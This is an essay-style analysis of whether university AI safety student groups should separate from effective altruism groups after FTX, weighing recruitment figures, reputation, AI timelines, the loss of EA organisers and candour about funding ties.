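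All of these measurements came before a new round of publicity about FTX in November 2026. Netflix released *The Altruists*, an eight-part drama about Bankman-Fried and Caroline Ellison, and Amazon scheduled a three-part documentary with prison interviews for 30 November. Both trace FTX's roots in effective altruism, according to The Ringer's *The Philosophy of SBF* (2026). CEA had been preparing for the Netflix series since at least the start of the year. Also in November, Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) reported an uproar over Manifund, an EA fundraising body that had hired Ellison as an administrator. Students who started university this autumn were mostly about 14 when FTX collapsed, and some of them will first hear of FTX and EA through the Netflix series.

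## Does separation protect AI safety or weaken it?

Separate groups appear to bring AI safety more students with technical skills, and would probably do so even if FTX had never failed. Whether they also protect the field from EA's scandals is much less certain. The clearest harm so far has been to EA groups, which have lost organisers to the new AI safety groups. Most of the arguments about separation appeared on the EA Forum between June and August 2023. William MacAskill favoured separation then, but by 2025 he had become uneasy about its effects on campuses.

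### Arguments that do not depend on reputation

Kuhan Jeyapragasan led Stanford's EA group before helping to set up MIT AI Alignment, a student group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* (community building), published in 2023, he reported that AI safety programmes at MIT had drawn about five times as many applications as EA programmes, with similar amounts of outreach. The gap was wider among applicants with relevant experience. The AI safety programmes attracted about two dozen students who had excelled in international science, mathematics and research competitions, while the EA programmes attracted very few. He believed the pattern was similar at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge, with slightly smaller ratios.

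He published no counts, and he was describing the year ChatGPT came out. The comparison is also weak evidence about the effect of the EA name. Many students at an engineering university want to learn about AI, so a course on AI would probably attract more of them than a course on doing good, even if nobody had heard of Bankman-Fried. Jeyapragasan gave roughly this explanation himself. But whatever the cause of the gap, a group that wants AI researchers has good reason to use the AI label. A commenter from Carnegie Mellon University added that few people there went to both AI safety and EA events, which suggests that the AI safety group was reaching new people.

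Jeyapragasan also found that graduate students and professors were more interested in groups that discussed a technical subject in depth. But when organisers from 13 AI safety groups compared notes in 2024, most said that graduate students were hard to attract.

Applications measure interest at the start of a course, but a commenter on Jeyapragasan's post pointed out that EA's strength is that many members stay for years and give the work much of their time and money. Jeyapragasan thought that concern for future generations was not the main motive for many, perhaps most, of the people working full-time on AI risk. He conceded, though, that strong ethical commitments might matter more in students' career choices than he estimated, and that many of the people he expected to have the most impact had joined EA before moving to AI. Nobody appears to have published figures on how many members of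 each kind of group still work on AI risk several years later.

Jessica McCurdy, who led CEA's university groups team, wrote a companion piece that leaned the other way. She noted that the successful AI safety groups were about a year old, well funded, based at top universities and run by unusually talented organisers, so their success might not last or spread. EA groups had a longer record, including a decent one of producing people who think carefully about problems. She also thought that an organiser with little feel for machine learning might send more people into AI safety by running an excellent EA group than a mediocre AI safety group. Her first point is weaker now, because the groups at Stanford, Oxford and Cambridge have all survived and there were about 70 AI safety groups worldwide by 2024, but her point about the organiser's own strengths still holds.

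McCurdy also worried that AI safety groups might send people into capabilities research, which aims to make AI more powerful. Jeyapragasan shared this worry, and two commenters on his post knew of people who had taken or applied for capabilities jobs after AI safety programmes, sometimes because they could not find safety jobs. One participant guessed that the groups produced about one capabilities researcher for every 20 safety researchers. Another thought the share of capabilities researchers was higher, but neither had data. EA groups also send people into AI, so a student group would not avoid this problem by keeping the EA name. It would need to help its members find safety jobs.

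Arden Koehler, who runs the website of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, was more concerned about how members would think. In *On focusing resources more on particular fields vs. EA per se* (2023), she supported a modest shift of resources towards particular fields, and thought AI safety's move into the mainstream was a strong reason for it. But she feared that people in a single-cause group would find it hard to ask whether the field was a good idea, because neither they nor their friends had joined to find the best way of doing good. She also valued EA for making it easier to change fields, since people who join it are often willing to work on whatever seems most important. If another problem became more urgent than AI, an EA group could redirect more people to it than an AI safety group could.

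Jeyapragasan answered that AI safety groups also have to set priorities, for example between technical research and government policy. Yet he admitted that the groups he knew had put less emphasis on careful reasoning, and that promoting it there felt "slightly unnatural". The EA label does not guarantee careful reasoning either. Replying to the former Columbia president's criticisms in *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, McCurdy wrote that CEA's most common reason for turning down groups was that their organisers agreed with EA's ideas without understanding the main arguments about them.

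In August 2023, in another comment on the same post, MacAskill argued for separation mainly to protect EA. He said that global health and animal welfare had their own movements outside EA, whereas AI safety had grown up largely inside it. He worried that AI safety would end up "eating EA". He thought EA would still be needed if AI progress slowed, if AI safety attracted so much attention that extra effort added little, or if the case for it proved wrong. A separate AI safety movement would leave EA room to keep asking how to do the most good. His comment did not mention FTX.

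One commenter replied that many people, including the commenter, had come to AI safety through EA's principles, and that EA should not push their work outside the movement. This commenter wanted EA to claim credit for its early work on AI as evidence that its methods succeed, and to protect the rest of the movement by investing more in its fundamentals. Another feared that separate conferences would stop people who worked on different causes from talking to each other. The commenters assumed, as MacAskill did, that EA was worth preserving, but disagreed with him about whether it could keep AI safety without being overwhelmed by it.

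### Arguments that depend on reputation

Jeyapragasan listed EA's scandals among his reasons for favouring AI safety groups, but he found that the scandals had affected students much less than he had expected. Most students he encountered treated FTX as an example of how crazy cryptocurrency was. Koehler thought brand damage was a weak reason for separation, because a few months of headlines and tweets were poor evidence of how the public felt.

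Koehler's colleague Niel Bowerman had argued that putting many causes under one label lets bad publicity about one spread to the rest, the same concern the scandal model addresses. Koehler accepted that separate fields would attract fewer attacks. But she thought separation might do more harm than good, since many people find comparing causes the most interesting part of EA, and she suspected that some of her colleagues had simply become less willing to face criticism after FTX.

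Jeyapragasan thought that paying organisers and hiring large venues looked stranger in a group devoted to altruism than in one devoted to AI. Open Philanthropy, the main funder, evidently did not think the AI label solved the problem. In 2024 it announced that it would stop paying undergraduates to organise either kind of group, partly so that students who already had unconventional ideas to explain would not also have to defend their pay. It continued to pay for food, retreats and other group expenses.

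Some of EA's leaders discussed this question privately in 2023. In March, Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy convened a working group with three of his colleagues, including Claire Zabel and James Snowden, along with Max Dalton and Nicole Ross from CEA, Bowerman from 80,000 Hours, and MacAskill. They met twice, then answered an anonymous survey, whose results appeared in *Update on cause area focus working group* (2023). On a scale from 0 (no damage) to 10 (catastrophic damage), they rated the harm to the EA brand from FTX and related events between 3 and 6, with a mean of 4.5.

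Nearly all of them wanted EA to put a larger share of its recruitment effort into particular causes rather than EA itself. Seven of the eight favoured generous funding for promising AI safety groups. But seven also opposed ending funding for EA group organisers, the eighth was neutral, and nobody wanted to abandon the term "effective altruism".

The ratings were quick guesses by people who ran or funded the organisations under discussion. Commenters objected that the group included nobody from animal welfare, and a member of EA's New York organisation wanted to hear from people who dealt with new members every week. The ratings show what some of EA's leaders believed about the damage, but they are poor evidence of what students thought. FTX also did not start the shift in funding. The member who wrote up the results said that Open Philanthropy was already moving towards cause-specific work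 independently of the group. A commenter who had argued for separate AI safety institutions before the collapse considered FTX a minor influence compared with the growing interest in AI risk, and thought that being "hidden behind donating 10% and going vegan" harmed AI safety.

At an August 2024 workshop for leaders of AI safety groups, student organisers voted 9 to 3.5 (they could split a vote) against the claim that it was fine to hold socials or co-working sessions jointly with the campus EA club. They voted 8 to 0.5 in favour of working with a campus AI ethics club if there was one, so they were wary of EA in particular. One reason they discussed for staying separate was concern about EA's reputation. Another was that students curious about AI might stay away from a group that seemed to belong to EA, and students curious about EA might avoid one that seemed to be about AI. They also mentioned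 motivation and the convenience of sharing organisers as reasons for closer ties. They remained unsure whether AI safety groups should actively distance themselves from EA, and one suggested compromise was occasional joint events.

### How much time students have

In a comment on Koehler's post, MacAskill argued that the choice depends partly on when transformative AI will arrive. If it comes within about ten years, a movement devoted to AI safety looks better. If it takes more than 30 years, EA looks better, because its members can change course as the world changes and its recruits have time to recruit others. He added that an 18-year-old will usually need at least five years to contribute meaningfully to AI safety, and so would miss half of a critical decade, which makes EA groups a better choice at universities than elsewhere.

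Many forecasts have shortened since then. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* (2025), a post of advice for organisers, noted that AI progress on tasks lasting several hours had been almost twice as fast as the researcher Ajeya Cotra expected, and cited the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's median date of 2027. An 18-year-old who joined a group this autumn would be ready in 2031 by MacAskill's estimate. His more generous 2025 estimate, of three years for a typical 20-year-old member, would make the date 2029.

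Shorter forecasts thus weaken his general case for EA, which rested on long timelines, but strengthen his point about the delay. If neither kind of group can prepare students in time, the groups should be compared by what their students could do afterwards, or what they could do if the forecasts are wrong. MacAskill thinks EA groups do better in both cases. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), he proposed that students prepare for problems such as the rights of AI systems and the use of AI to seize political power. Many of these problems would still matter after researchers had solved alignment or failed to.

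The weak point in this argument is the length of the delay. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* advised organisers to concentrate on graduate students and skilled researchers who could have an effect within two or three years. A commenter replied that newcomers had often produced some of the best AI safety work, and that undergraduates would often be better prospects over so short a period. Someone pointed out to MacAskill that political work may need even less preparation, since a first-year student can organise a petition. Another commenter disputed MacAskill's link between short timelines and AI safety groups, arguing that if events move very fast, people who can switch quickly to a new problem become more valuable, and that EA is meant to produce such people.

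### The loss of EA organisers

McCurdy warned in 2023 that one kind of student group tends to crowd out another. Campuses once had separate groups for 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, and EA groups displaced almost all of them. In October 2025, MacAskill wrote that AI safety groups were often displacing EA groups in turn. He called the shift "probably an error, at least in extent", but said he did not know the details of local groups.

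An organiser of the University of Chicago's EA group had heard from organisers at other universities that many EA groups had closed or shrunk. He attributed much of this to a "brain drain" towards AI safety groups. His evidence was second-hand, and no one seems to have counted the groups that closed for this reason. But his account fits what happened at Stanford, where CEA had to revive the EA group some time after the AI group split off.

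Separation has therefore not given EA the breathing space that MacAskill hoped for in 2023, at least on some campuses. A student group depends on a few committed people, and if they are the ones who care most about AI, they may all leave for a separate AI safety group. AI safety could eventually suffer as well. According to MacAskill, others had argued to him that people with an EA mindset tend to achieve far more in AI safety than those without one. He quoted a list by Caleb Parikh of prominent AI safety figures with at least loose ties to EA. But EA was the main route into AI safety when many of them began, so the list doesn't show whether the next generation will need EA.

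MacAskill would like campuses to have both an EA group and an AI safety group where possible, with shared events and a broader range of AI topics in the AI safety group. He takes seriously the objection that a campus with only an EA group would miss the chance to recruit while interest in AI safety is booming. One organiser can help both groups. At the University of Virginia, Jason Chin founded the Virginia AI Security Initiative in his final year and also played a small part in reviving the EA group.

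Running one programme for everybody has become harder. In early 2026 Matt Reardon, a former careers adviser at 80,000 Hours who wants to revive local EA communities, argued that EA was already becoming more professional and its members increasingly agreed that AI mattered most, and that FTX accelerated both trends. He considered a separate AI safety field a worthwhile experiment, but thought that after FTX it became the only refuge for people who might otherwise have kept EA going. A commenter replied that half of a potential audience now sees AI as the biggest issue in the world and the other half sees it as overhyped, so few events suit both, which is a practical reason for separate groups unrelated to the scandal.

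### Candour

A separate name can make a group more honest. Six of the eight members of the 2023 working group agreed that a significant part of EA outreach understated how much it was motivated by concern about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), and that this was a problem. An EA group misleads a student who came to learn about malaria if its organisers mainly hope to produce AI safety researchers. If they call it an AI safety group and explain which risks they have in mind, the student knows what the organisers want.

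The name is also accurate when the group's members and activities differ from those of the EA group, as they apparently did at Carnegie Mellon. It becomes misleading when organisers use it to hide something that would affect a student's decision to join. Jeyapragasan thought AI safety groups should have leaders who were strongly motivated to reduce existential risk, and he expected members to meet people from EA and some to warm to its ideas. Organisers can hope for this without deceiving anyone, as long as they answer plainly when students ask about their motives and funding.

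At the 2024 workshop, organisers voted 9 to 0.5 that advertising should mention catastrophic risks. But they voted 8 to 3.5 against being "as truthful as possible" in outreach, "including being ~doomy". The wording combined honesty with gloom, so we can't tell which they were rejecting.

Student AI safety groups' financial links to EA now take longer to explain. Open Philanthropy once funded both EA and AI safety groups through a single programme. It moved the EA groups to CEA, then in 2025 handed most of the AI safety groups to Kairos. An organiser can truthfully say that a grant comes from Kairos, but a student who wants to know about links to EA would also need to hear this history.

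Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, criticised Open Philanthropy's decision on stipends, arguing that people who compromise their principles to protect their reputation usually look "more shady" as a result. Another commenter answered that a funder can consider reputational harm when deciding on a grant without betraying any principle. Habryka's argument applies more strongly to concealed ties than to stipends, because a reporter can find the ties, as the *Washington Post* did at Stanford.

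Anthropic has already faced this criticism. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* lists easily documented links. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, and CEA's chief executive sat on the trust that can exercise significant control over the company. Playing down ties like these gives critics a complaint about honesty on top of any they had about EA.

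Some people avoid the EA label for reasons other than FTX. Reardon blamed people's use of "EA-adjacent" largely on the trauma of the collapse, but others in the discussion of *EA Adjacency as FTX Trauma* mentioned disappointment with EA's leaders, worries about future jobs, and the difficulty of claiming a label that outsiders associate with only one faction. One person from Britain said that many people in EA fields there had avoided the label before 2020. *Variously Effective Altruism* (2025) describes the brand as toxic, but attributes this mainly to EA making people who don't support its causes feel that they are bad.

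Some AI safety researchers still openly call themselves effective altruists. In an April post in *Neel Nanda's Quick takes*, Nanda (2025) wrote that he identified as an effective altruist, "not EA adjacent", and that his opposition to the fraud at FTX had no bearing on whether he endorsed EA's philosophy. A student organiser could also identify openly as an effective altruist while running an AI safety group that does not ask members to share those views.
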